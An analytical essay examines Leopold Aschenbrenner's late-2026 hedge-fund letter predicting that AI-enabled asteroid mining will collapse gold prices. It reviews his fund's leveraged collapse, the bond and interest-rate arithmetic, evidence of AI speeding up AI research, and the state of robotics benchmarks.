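# Aschenbrenner's prediction that asteroid mining will collapse the price of gold

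## The letter and its author

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German AI researcher turned investor who runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on artificial intelligence. In a letter to the fund's investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted that asteroid mining will make gold plentiful and cause its price to collapse. He expects AI-accelerated progress to make asteroid mining possible in the early 2030s.

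Investors have long treated gold as a store of value, so this would be a strange prediction from almost anyone. It got attention because Aschenbrenner had been right about AI early, made a fortune from it, and then lost most of that fortune in one month.

### From OpenAI to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University in 2021, at 19, and went to work for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues recount in *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* (2026). FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people.

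OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He disputes this, saying that he sent a harmless brainstorming note to three outside researchers for comment, and that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he wrote warning the board that the company's security was too weak against foreign spies. OpenAI denies that the memo had anything to do with the dismissal.

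Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. Its central argument was that AI would soon be able to do AI research, and that a very large number of such systems working at once could make a decade of progress in less than a year. *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (Cassidy, 2026) gives the essay's dates as 2027 for human-level AI and 2030 for AI far beyond that level. The letter of November 2026 gives the second date as 2028.

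His reputation as a forecaster rests on that essay. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who says the essay correctly predicted spending on AI infrastructure to rival the US defence budget, Chinese spies targeting AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. This is a good record, but it covers only AI and where the money for AI would go. These predictions didn't test Aschenbrenner's judgement of geology, spaceflight or the market for precious metals.

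### The fund's rise and its July collapse

Aschenbrenner turned the essay into an investment strategy. He reasoned that if AI was going to need enormous quantities of chips, memory, data centres and power stations, the companies that supply them were undervalued. Sources differ on when his hedge fund launched. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) gives July 2024, while *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives November 2024. He started with about $225 million, according to 龙's *本轮牛市“最大神话”落幕*, and his backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the trading firm Jane Street.

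The returns were extraordinary. The middle column below combines the figures Varun lists with the third-quarter loss the letter reports. The last column shows the compounded return.

| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested on 1 April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
| July–September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
| October–December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | $1,868 |
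| July–September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

So an early investor was still far ahead after the crash, but most of the money in the fund arrived later. Garfinkle put the fund at a little over $1.5 billion in October 2025. At the rates in the table, that would have grown to about $12.6 billion by the end of June 2026. Son and Jin et al. both reported a much higher peak of $45 billion, though Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, called it a $24 billion fund. The larger figure may include shares bought on credit, which might explain the gap. Either way, much of the total must have been new or borrowed money. Investors who joined in the spring of 2026 missed most of the gains and took the full loss.

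The loss came from borrowing. Borrowing to buy shares, known as leverage, increases both a fund's gains and its losses relative to its own money. Son reports leverage of up to 400%. With four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own, a fund loses everything if the shares fall by 25%. Before that happens, the banks that lent the money demand cash, which is a margin call, and a fund that can't find the cash has to sell shares.

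In July 2026 AI shares fell hard. Faber reported that four of the fund's largest holdings from the spring, including the memory makers Micron and Sandisk, dropped by more than 35% that month. The fund had also sold short the shares of software companies such as Adobe, borrowing the shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Those shares rose, so the fund lost money on both its holdings and its short positions. Its survival suggests that the 400% was a peak, or that it applied to only part of the portfolio.

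On 29 July the fund began looking for buyers. It sold about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, in less than 24 hours, according to the Financial Times as cited by 李 in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. (龙 gives 36 hours.) It kept its private investments, including a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. About a day after the sale, the US central bank left interest rates unchanged, and the shares the fund had just sold jumped by 15% to 29%, 虎嗅网 adds. In August the US markets regulator subpoenaed four large banks about the timing of trades around the collapse. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the regulator had accused nobody.

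Estimates of the loss range from $30 billion (Ramesh, 2026, *AI investor loses $30B, warns 2027 could be the last 'normal year'*) to $35 billion (Varun). The lower figure is about a 67% loss on $45 billion, and the higher is the fall from $45 billion to the $10 billion that Son reports as remaining.

According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, the letter reports a loss of 65% after fees for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to the end of September. The two figures are consistent if the fund was up 439% before the third quarter. It would then have held 5.39 times what it started the year with, and 35% of 5.39 is 1.89.

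The crash has some bearing on the gold prediction, but the fund's failure was one of borrowing and not obviously one of forecasting. A person can be right about where a price will end up and still go broke before it gets there. The episode does show that Aschenbrenner's confidence in his forecasts once led him to take risks that nearly destroyed the fund, and readers of his next forecasts might keep that in mind.

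### What the letter covers and how it became public

Hedge funds normally send such letters to their investors in confidence. The Wall Street Journal reported the third-quarter loss on 25 November. A stock analyst later posted the full letter online, according to a Business Insider story that Dina cites. Ramesh says it leaked on the social network X. The Next Web had not independently reviewed the letter when it published Dina's article.

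Everything about the letter from here on comes from press reports, not its full text, and their paraphrases vary. Ramesh writes that gold will become "worthless", while The Next Web reports the much weaker claim that it will lose value.

Part of the letter covers July and its consequences. The fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and stopped accepting new money for now, and Aschenbrenner is hiring a chief risk officer. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote, in a line that Dina takes from the Journal. Because the fund has suspended short selling, it is not currently betting against gold in the usual way, whatever Aschenbrenner believes about the metal.

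Most of the reported content is about AI. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, summarises the main forecasts. By the end of 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading laboratories will together be earning at a rate of more than $1 trillion a year. Over the same period, many established businesses will lose their protection from competitors, and more than 400 of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index may turn out to have little value. The fund's holdings follow from these forecasts. Its largest private investment is Anthropic, and it also owns shares in makers of computer memory and in energy and computing companies.

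US companies outside finance are worth about $77 trillion on the stock market. According to 虎嗅网, the letter estimates that about $44 trillion of that is human skill and intellectual property that appears on no balance sheet. The letter argues that so much value should vanish because investors will have to reprice this skill if AI can supply it cheaply. It includes gold and property as other assets whose prices depend on being hard to produce.

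The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as a summary of how far apart Silicon Valley and Wall Street now are. That seems fair, because a reader who expects superintelligence in 2028 would see the remark about asteroid gold as a fairly minor corollary, while one who doesn't would see it as a reason to stop reading.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

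Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not design an engine or plan a factory would not qualify. The gold prediction depends on this broad definition because mining an asteroid takes engineering, navigation, metallurgy and logistics, and excelling at one doesn't make up for failing at another.

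Recursive self-improvement is supposed to get AI to that level quickly. AI does some of the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does more of that research, faster. According to 晓静, models write the code for training new models, look for better algorithms, analyse experimental results and help develop their successors. Aschenbrenner divides the process into two stages. In the first, which he thinks has begun, AI improves the software, so the same chips yield a more capable model. In the second, from 2028, AI helps design chips and robots help build data centres, so the supply of computing power grows faster.

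A loop of this kind accelerates if each round of improvement makes the next one easier, but it can slow down, even while AI does all the work, if each round uses up the easy ideas and leaves harder ones. Physical limits also matter, and 虎嗅网 points to power grid connections and the number of experiments a laboratory can run. The second stage is the important one for gold because software alone can't mine it.

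### Why investors treat gold as safe

A safe asset is one that investors expect to hold its value when other investments fall. Government bonds are the usual example, but a government can default on its bonds or let inflation erode their value. Gold has no issuer that can default, it doesn't rust or decay, and no central bank can print it. Mines add only a little each year to the above-ground stock, which is all the gold ever mined that still exists as jewellery, bars, coins and components. People who fear that money or bonds will lose value therefore buy gold.

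Although gold is considered a safe asset, its price can fall for long periods. It fell for much of the 1980s and 1990s, and a person who bought at the 1980 peak waited decades to get the money back. Gold also pays no interest or dividends, so its owner depends entirely on what the next buyer will pay. A company whose product becomes cheap may still earn something by selling more of it, but a gold owner has no such income to fall back on. If asteroid mining ended gold's scarcity, the owner would be left with a metal valued for its appearance and its use in electronics.

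Wojciechowska (2026), in *Od załamania funduszu po górnictwo kosmiczne*, calls the letter's picture an extreme vision and notes that it extends even to havens people have trusted for thousands of years. For most of that time, the threats to gold's value were familiar, such as a new mine or a government selling its reserves, but asteroids would be a new source of gold.

### The links of the gold prediction

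The prediction is a chain, and each link depends on the ones before it, except for the third, which is a fact about rocks:

1. AI speeds up research, including research on AI, until it reaches superintelligence.
2. That progress produces robots able to do difficult physical work cheaply and in large numbers.
3. Asteroids within reach contain enough gold, in a concentrated enough form, to be worth mining.
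4. Spacecraft can get there, extract the gold and bring it to Earth for less than it sells for.
5. The new supply is large enough, compared with the gold that people already own and want, to make the price collapse.

A long chain of predictions is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. The 80% is only an illustration, and someone who is sure of superintelligence will put some of the links much higher, but no amount of intelligence changes how much gold an asteroid contains. The timing is also demanding, because the second and fourth links have to go from forecast to working machinery within a few years of 2028.

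## What the letter says about gold

The gold prediction, as the press quotes it, is two sentences long, and Landymore (2026) quotes both in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*. Aschenbrenner first tells the investor, "With your long-duration bond portfolio wiped out, you park your wealth in gold." Unfortunately, he then writes, "if AI-accelerated technological progress means that we are able to mine" asteroids early in the 2030s, "gold will become ample, and prices will collapse."

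The tone is wry, with an imaginary investor running from one supposedly safe asset to the next as each one fails. Aschenbrenner makes a similar joke about the *Mona Lisa*, which he expects to keep its value but which, unfortunately, the French Republic isn't selling. That line appears in RT en Español's *Oro, inmuebles y Nvidia* (2026). He may still be serious about gold, but he probably didn't mean this sentence to be as important as the headlines make it.

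### What the claim commits him to

It seems fair to call the passage a prediction, but one without a probability. Read strictly, it describes what would happen to the price of gold if people could mine asteroids in the early 2030s, and Aschenbrenner doesn't assert that they will. On that reading, he could say he was never wrong if there are no asteroid mines by 2035. But that reading is too generous, because the rest of the letter forecasts superintelligence in 2028, and someone who believes that presumably thinks the condition has a good chance of being met.

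Aschenbrenner gives no target price for gold, no tonnage and no cost of getting the metal to Earth, though he does put numbers on other forecasts in the letter. According to 格隆汇's *黄金房产不再避险？“AI股神”预测* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, he predicts that AI will do 95% of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027. He also gives a chance of about 10% that an AI accident leads regulators to halt AI development altogether, in which case shares might fall by 80%. Such a halt would also undermine the gold prediction, which depends first on AI development continuing.

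"Collapse" could therefore mean many things. Gold lost about 70% of its price in its long slide after 1980, and many people would call that a collapse. Another fall of that size in the 2030s would not show that Aschenbrenner was right unless asteroid gold had caused it.

The passage gives a date for the mining but not for the fall in price. The price might start to fall years earlier, if gold owners expected the mines and sold, or years later, since the first mine would probably produce very little.

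"Able to mine" is also a weaker condition than the conclusion needs, because people can often do something long before it is profitable. An asteroid mine might also produce water for rocket fuel and never send any gold to Earth, which would meet the condition without affecting the price of gold. Aschenbrenner goes straight from the ability to mine to "ample" gold, but most of the difficulty is in getting from one to the other.

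### Robots are in another part of the letter

Neither sentence mentions robots. In the press reports, they appear in the letter's discussion of property. According to *“AI神童”抛出五大惊人预测* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency 财联社, the letter describes robot crews making grand buildings much cheaper to replace and large numbers of robots letting industry move to deserts and oceans. Aschenbrenner adds that industry might eventually leave the planet, which is the closest the reported passages come to putting robots in space. According to 虎嗅网, he has the first robots building data centres and chip factories on the ground.

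The quoted sentence mentions only technological progress in general, so the robot miners are an inference from the rest of the letter. The inference is sensible, because an asteroid has no air and sending human miners would be very expensive. But Landymore attributes the forecast to faster advances in space travel, and Wojciechowska mentions better propulsion in particular. The sentence is consistent with all of these explanations, and with methods that nobody has thought of yet.

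### How the coverage changed the claim

Several reports left out Aschenbrenner's "if". In 财联社's version, asteroid mining becomes practical by the early 2030s, gold from space floods the market and the price plunges. *Бывший сотрудник OpenAI предсказал падение цен на золото и жильё*, from the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, dates the price crash, rather than the mining, to the early 2030s. It adds that technology will make the mining profitable, which the argument requires but Aschenbrenner didn't write.

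Other outlets changed one part of the prediction and kept another. RT en Español states flatly that asteroid mining will bring down the gold price, then restores the condition in the next paragraph. *前 OpenAI 研究员阿申布伦纳预警“人工超级智能* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, brings commercial mining forward to the end of the 2020s but says only that gold may lose much of its value. 格隆汇 is more careful than either. It says that the mining may become feasible and that the new metal would push the price down, but adds that space mining is still only a forecast.

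Landymore and Wojciechowska also describe a larger fall. Landymore uses the word "worthless", and Wojciechowska says gold would end up at the price of common raw materials. An ounce of copper costs well under a dollar, so gold would have to lose more than 99.9% of its price to match it. A 90% fall would ruin many gold owners and certainly count as a collapse, but gold would still cost far more than copper.

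The strangest addition is investment advice, which the quoted passage does not contain. Landymore opens with a quip that people might as well start selling their bullion now, and presents this as Aschenbrenner's view. A day later, Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Исследователь из OpenAI заявил, что цена золота упадет до минимума* (2026) reported that he advises selling gold. The passage is a warning that gold might fail as a refuge, and an investor could accept that warning and still hold gold for several years.

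### Why the passage starts with bonds

A bond is a tradable loan whose borrower promises fixed payments on fixed dates. Its duration is roughly the average time the owner waits for those payments. Cautious investors such as pension funds have traditionally chosen long-duration bonds, so these are a natural starting point for Aschenbrenner's imaginary investor.

Wojciechowska mentions investors fleeing a collapsing market for long-term bonds, but the coverage leaves out Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting the collapse. Default or inflation could cause it, but a large rise in interest rates, which an AI boom might bring about, best fits the rest of the letter.

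Higher interest rates reduce the price of existing bonds because the payments on those bonds are fixed. If new bonds offer 10%, nobody will pay full price for an old one that offers 5%. The arithmetic is simplest for a zero-coupon bond, which pays no interest along the way and a single sum at the end:

price = final payment / (1 + yield)^years

The yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets by holding the bond to the end. At a yield of 5%, a bond that will pay $1,000 in 30 years costs about $231, because $231 growing by 5% a year reaches $1,000 in that time. At 10%, the same bond costs only about $57. If yields jump from 5% to 10%, the bond therefore loses about 75% of its price.

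The table shows how much a zero-coupon bond loses when its yield suddenly rises from 5%.

| New yield | 1-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −24.8% |
| 7% | −1.9% | −17.2% | −43.2% |
| 10% | −4.5% | −37.2% | −75.2% |

This is why Aschenbrenner specifies long-duration bonds. Someone with one-year bonds would barely notice the change, and could soon reinvest at the higher rate.

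Even so, "wiped out" is strong language. Most long-term government bonds pay regular interest, which reduces the loss because the owner gets some of the money back early. A 30-year bond that pays 5% a year loses about 47% of its value when yields rise from 5% to 10%. To lose 75%, yields would have to reach about 20%. An investor who had bought the bonds with borrowed money could lose everything at a much lower yield.

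An owner who can wait 30 years still gets the full $1,000 from the zero-coupon bond if the borrower pays. But the owner still loses, because the same money could have earned twice as much elsewhere, and anyone who has to sell early sells at a loss.

Interest rates have recently risen, as the passage's argument requires, but only slightly. The US central bank raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 16 September 2026, its first increase in three years, according to 虎嗅网. That is a short-term rate, and long-term yields don't have to follow it. If they did rise by the same amount, a 30-year zero-coupon bond yielding 5% would lose about 7% of its value.

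### Whether AI growth would raise interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that the prospect of very powerful AI should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). They reason that someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to offer more interest to attract them.

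Economists often summarise this in a formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected yearly growth of people's consumption, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting. The term γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 9% gives 10%. These values are only illustrative, and a higher γ would make rates rise faster with growth.

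Expecting deadly AI also raises real interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a retirement they don't expect to reach. Chow and colleagues therefore treated the low long-term real rates at the time as evidence that markets expected neither kind of AI soon.

Aschenbrenner could accept their formula and draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence is coming in 2028 and bond yields don't reflect it, the yields are wrong and the owners of long-term bonds will lose money. This would fit the letter's general complaint about markets. By 格隆汇's account, the letter says that prices imply AI will progress at only 0.3 to 0.6 times its earlier speed, while Aschenbrenner expects three years' worth of progress in 2027 alone.

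He also expects an enormous boom, which much of the coverage missed. Landymore and 东方财富网 report that AI could destroy $500 trillion of wealth. According to 虎嗅网, he also predicts in the letter that AI will create more than $500 trillion. Only the new wealth matters here, because people who expect to share in it have less reason to save.

The main reply to Chow and colleagues is that many people may not expect to share in the growth. A worker who thinks that AI might take their job has a good reason to save more. If most of the gains go to the owners of a few AI companies, average growth could be very high while most savers expect little growth in their own consumption. More saving would push interest rates down.

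The formula can include the effect of uncertainty:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

The new term, σ, is the uncertainty about each year's growth. Suppose growth is still 9%, the other earlier values are unchanged, and σ is 20 percentage points, which is a huge amount of uncertainty for a whole economy. The last term then subtracts 4 percentage points, which lowers the real rate from 10% to 6%. In this example, uncertainty on its own offsets less than half of the effect of growth. The unequal distribution of the gains seems to be the stronger of the reply's two arguments, because it reduces g for the people who save.

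Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the connection in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken each release as a sign of faster growth ahead, yields should have risen. The result counts against the theory, but it covers few releases, and a model that disappointed investors could also have lowered yields. Investors' reactions to the chatbots of those years may also be a poor guide to how they would react to an actual economic boom.

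A boom as large as the one in the letter would probably raise real interest rates considerably, if only because companies would borrow heavily to build data centres and factories. That makes the letter's sentence about bonds plausible, but it also makes the investor's next move a little odd. Gold pays no interest, so the higher rates that pushed bonds down would also make gold less attractive, even before anyone mined an asteroid.

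## From faster AI research to capable robots

Aschenbrenner's predicted path to asteroid mining starts with software and reaches robots later. The dates below come from 凤凰AI研究院's article *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, except for the row "From 2028", which comes from 晓静.

| Date | What the letter expects |
| --- | --- |
| June 2027 | Claude does half of Anthropic's research and development by itself |
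| November 2027 | Claude does 95% of it |
| Late 2027 | Automated AI researchers outperform human ones, and robotics has its "ChatGPT moment" |
| 2028 | Full superintelligence |
| From 2028 | AI designs chips, and robots build data centres and chip factories |
| Early 2030s | Asteroid mining, if progress makes it possible |

The coverage gives no steps between the last two rows. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 and the mines start work between 2030 and 2033, there are two to five years to design, build, test and launch the machines and start them working on an asteroid. The flight alone could take much of that time. Any delay in superintelligence would shorten this period, so its arrival in 2030 would leave at most three years.

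A "ChatGPT moment" would presumably be a product that makes the abilities of robots obvious to everyone, as ChatGPT did for language models in late 2022. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months because those people already had phones and computers, whereas each robot has to be manufactured. Even if the moment arrives on schedule, it will come at the start of a robot boom, when most of the robots have yet to be built.

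The forecasts for June and November 2027 depend on a curve projecting how much of its research Anthropic will have automated. Aschenbrenner concedes that he assumed this curve and did not fit it to data, 凤凰AI研究院 reports. The curve therefore only shows what would happen if progress took that shape, and readers can't check how closely it fits measurements, as they could with a fitted curve.

The assumption has some support. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, got similar dates by extrapolating Anthropic's internal figures, in a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and he considers near full automation plausible by the end of the year. But Claude would be leading that research under human supervision, which is a lesser milestone than doing it alone.

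Automating 95% of the work is also worth less than it sounds. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then speeds up by this factor, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if Claude did its share instantly, automating half the work would only double the pace. Automating 95% would multiply it by 20, because the remaining 5% would still limit it.

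### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

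The published number behind this estimate, 1.9, comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The choice of method matters a lot, since an acceleration of 1.1 would hardly be worth reporting. METR relied more on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the conclusion for themselves.

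There are some reasons to trust METR's result. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result doesn't look like wishful thinking. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

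Doubling the pace of progress takes more help from AI than one might think. According to 凤凰AI研究院, the letter says that effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year, with better hardware and better algorithms each contributing a factor of about three. If hardware keeps growing at its old pace, only the algorithms can speed up, so

overall speed = (1 + a) / 2

where a is how many times faster than before the algorithms are improving. The letter puts a at 2 to 3. That gives an overall speed of 1.5 to 2, which is also the range that 晓静 reports from the letter.

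In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what this implies for the researchers' productivity. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, the speed of progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while Anthropic's staff informally say twelve times.

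The same formulas show what the letter's forecast for 2027 would require. Three years of progress in one year is an overall speed of 3, so the algorithms would have to improve 5 times as fast as they used to. That would take 25 times the old amount of labour, and more once the easy ideas run out. But if Cotra's guess of ten is right, researchers are already a good part of the way there. Better AI would speed them up again, and Cotra's naive extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence within a year.

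The loop is limited by how many experiments can be run. Aschenbrenner concedes that AI can write 50 times as much code while the number of experiments only about doubles, because experiments need scarce chips and some of the work needs human judgement. Human attention is another limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become the bottleneck at the company, where AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

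Code output is a poor measure of progress. The letter, as reported in 虎嗅's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), says that Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, compared with 5.1 times at OpenAI. Anthropic would be far ahead of OpenAI if code output measured progress, but it isn't. Benchmarks can mislead too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

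In contrast to METR's doubling, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and investment.

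At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report. A speed-up may have appeared in the weeks between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely.

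The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but treating Anthropic as typical would overstate the case. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with a weaker effect elsewhere. The gold prediction requires only one laboratory to reach superintelligence.

### Forecasts of superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a timeline close to Aschenbrenner's 2028. It expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be slightly ahead of the letter's schedule.

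The researcher Ege Erdil is much more doubtful. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts are about slightly different events, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. Someone who agrees with Erdil can still give Aschenbrenner's date a one in five chance, which is high for something so consequential. But if full automation comes in 2040, robots would need a great deal of engineering by humans to open asteroid mines in the early 2030s.

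### Robots in the laboratory

The letter's main reported evidence on robots is a benchmark called RoboDojo. According to 虎嗅, GPT-6 Astra scored about 29 on it, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 65 two months later without special training.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 tasks for a pair of simulated robot arms. The tasks test five abilities: coping with unfamiliar scenes, remembering, working precisely, finishing long sequences and following open-ended instructions. In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot later has to pick out another of the same type. Some scenes have up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table.

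A score of 65 is impressive for a model that wasn't trained to control robots, but it was achieved in simulation. Chen and colleagues added 18 tasks on real robots because, they say, simulation can't fully reproduce contact physics, motor errors or sensor noise. 虎嗅 says that a whole industry lies between a simulated benchmark and the physical world.

Apple's researchers have narrowed that gap a little. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a real robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. It could write code to move the arm but had no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing. It completed 104 of 108 trials of tabletop tasks such as sorting tools and nesting cups, while two systems built specially for robots completed 49 and 30.

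Some of its solutions were clever. In one trial, a bowl too wide for the gripper lay upside down on a bin. The model slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

The most important result for Aschenbrenner's argument is probably that a better general model made a robot more capable without anyone having to collect new robot data. On a simulated test of 120 tasks, the older Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 83%, with the same software connecting each model to the robot. If such gains continue, faster AI research should lead fairly directly to more capable robots, at least as far as their intelligence is concerned.

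Practice helps as well. On RoboDojo, Opus 5.5 began with a success rate of 26%. After practising each task up to 48 times and keeping notes and code from its attempts, it reached 84% on new layouts. In a task with mahjong tiles, the model compared a failed attempt with a successful one and worked out that it had been standing the tile upside down. (The 84% flatters it slightly, because Bagherieh and colleagues ran the practice five times per task and used the best run.)

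The real arm was very slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm was idle for 211 of those seconds while the model reasoned. The model also can't change a movement once it has begun, which is a problem if an object slips or rolls away.

Its reliability, though good for a laboratory, is poor for a mine. At a 96.3% success rate per task, a robot would complete 100 such tasks in a row only about 2% of the time. In a factory, a technician can pick up whatever the robot dropped, but robots in an asteroid mine would have to recover from every failure by themselves.

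Progress is fast, though. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that relative capabilities in its index of robot benchmarks rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. The index is based on odds, so a ninefold rise turns an even chance of beating a rival system into a 90% chance. On five long-running benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% over the same three months. Playground adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

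### Robots at work

Results are worse on tests closer to paid work. Robots' Last Exam, released in November 2026, takes its scenes from real jobs such as making bubble tea and coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the models that Playground credits with the recent acceleration, both scored zero on physical manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

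Another simulated contest helps explain the difference. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but that all four models lost to a specialised system at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it only after a hint to use the handles. Noisy or partly blocked camera images made every model worse, which would matter in dusty places.

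The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* compared the state of robotics in August 2026 to a 2019 language model whose text was fluent but often made no sense. Robots still struggled to untangle cables and chop vegetables. The robots in the letter's second stage will soon have to get better at untangling cables, because data centres contain many of them.

Factories already use millions of robots, and some mines use driverless trucks. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements in a space that engineers have arranged around them, and the trucks follow mapped routes. People deal with problems such as a jammed part or a flat tyre. This kind of automation can be very productive, but people have to prepare the site first, which the robots in Aschenbrenner's argument would have to do themselves.

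### Robots that build robots

If such robots do arrive, they could multiply quickly. A human worker takes about twenty years to grow up and train, while a robot with the right software can start work on the day it leaves the factory. If robots can also build the factories, their number grows exponentially:

number of robots = starting number × 2^(years / doubling time)

Starting from 10,000 capable robots, an arbitrary figure, the doubling time makes an enormous difference.

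| Doubling time | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 320,000 |
| 6 months | 160,000 | 10 million |
| 3 months | 2.6 million | 10 billion |

There is some reason to expect a short doubling time. The world makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year, and a humanoid robot needs much less metal than a car, so converted car factories could produce a lot of robots. Carmakers have switched to other products before. Ford started building its Willow Run plant in Michigan in 1941, and by 1944 the plant was producing about one B-24 bomber an hour. But that took three years, even with the urgency of a world war and an aeroplane that already flew.

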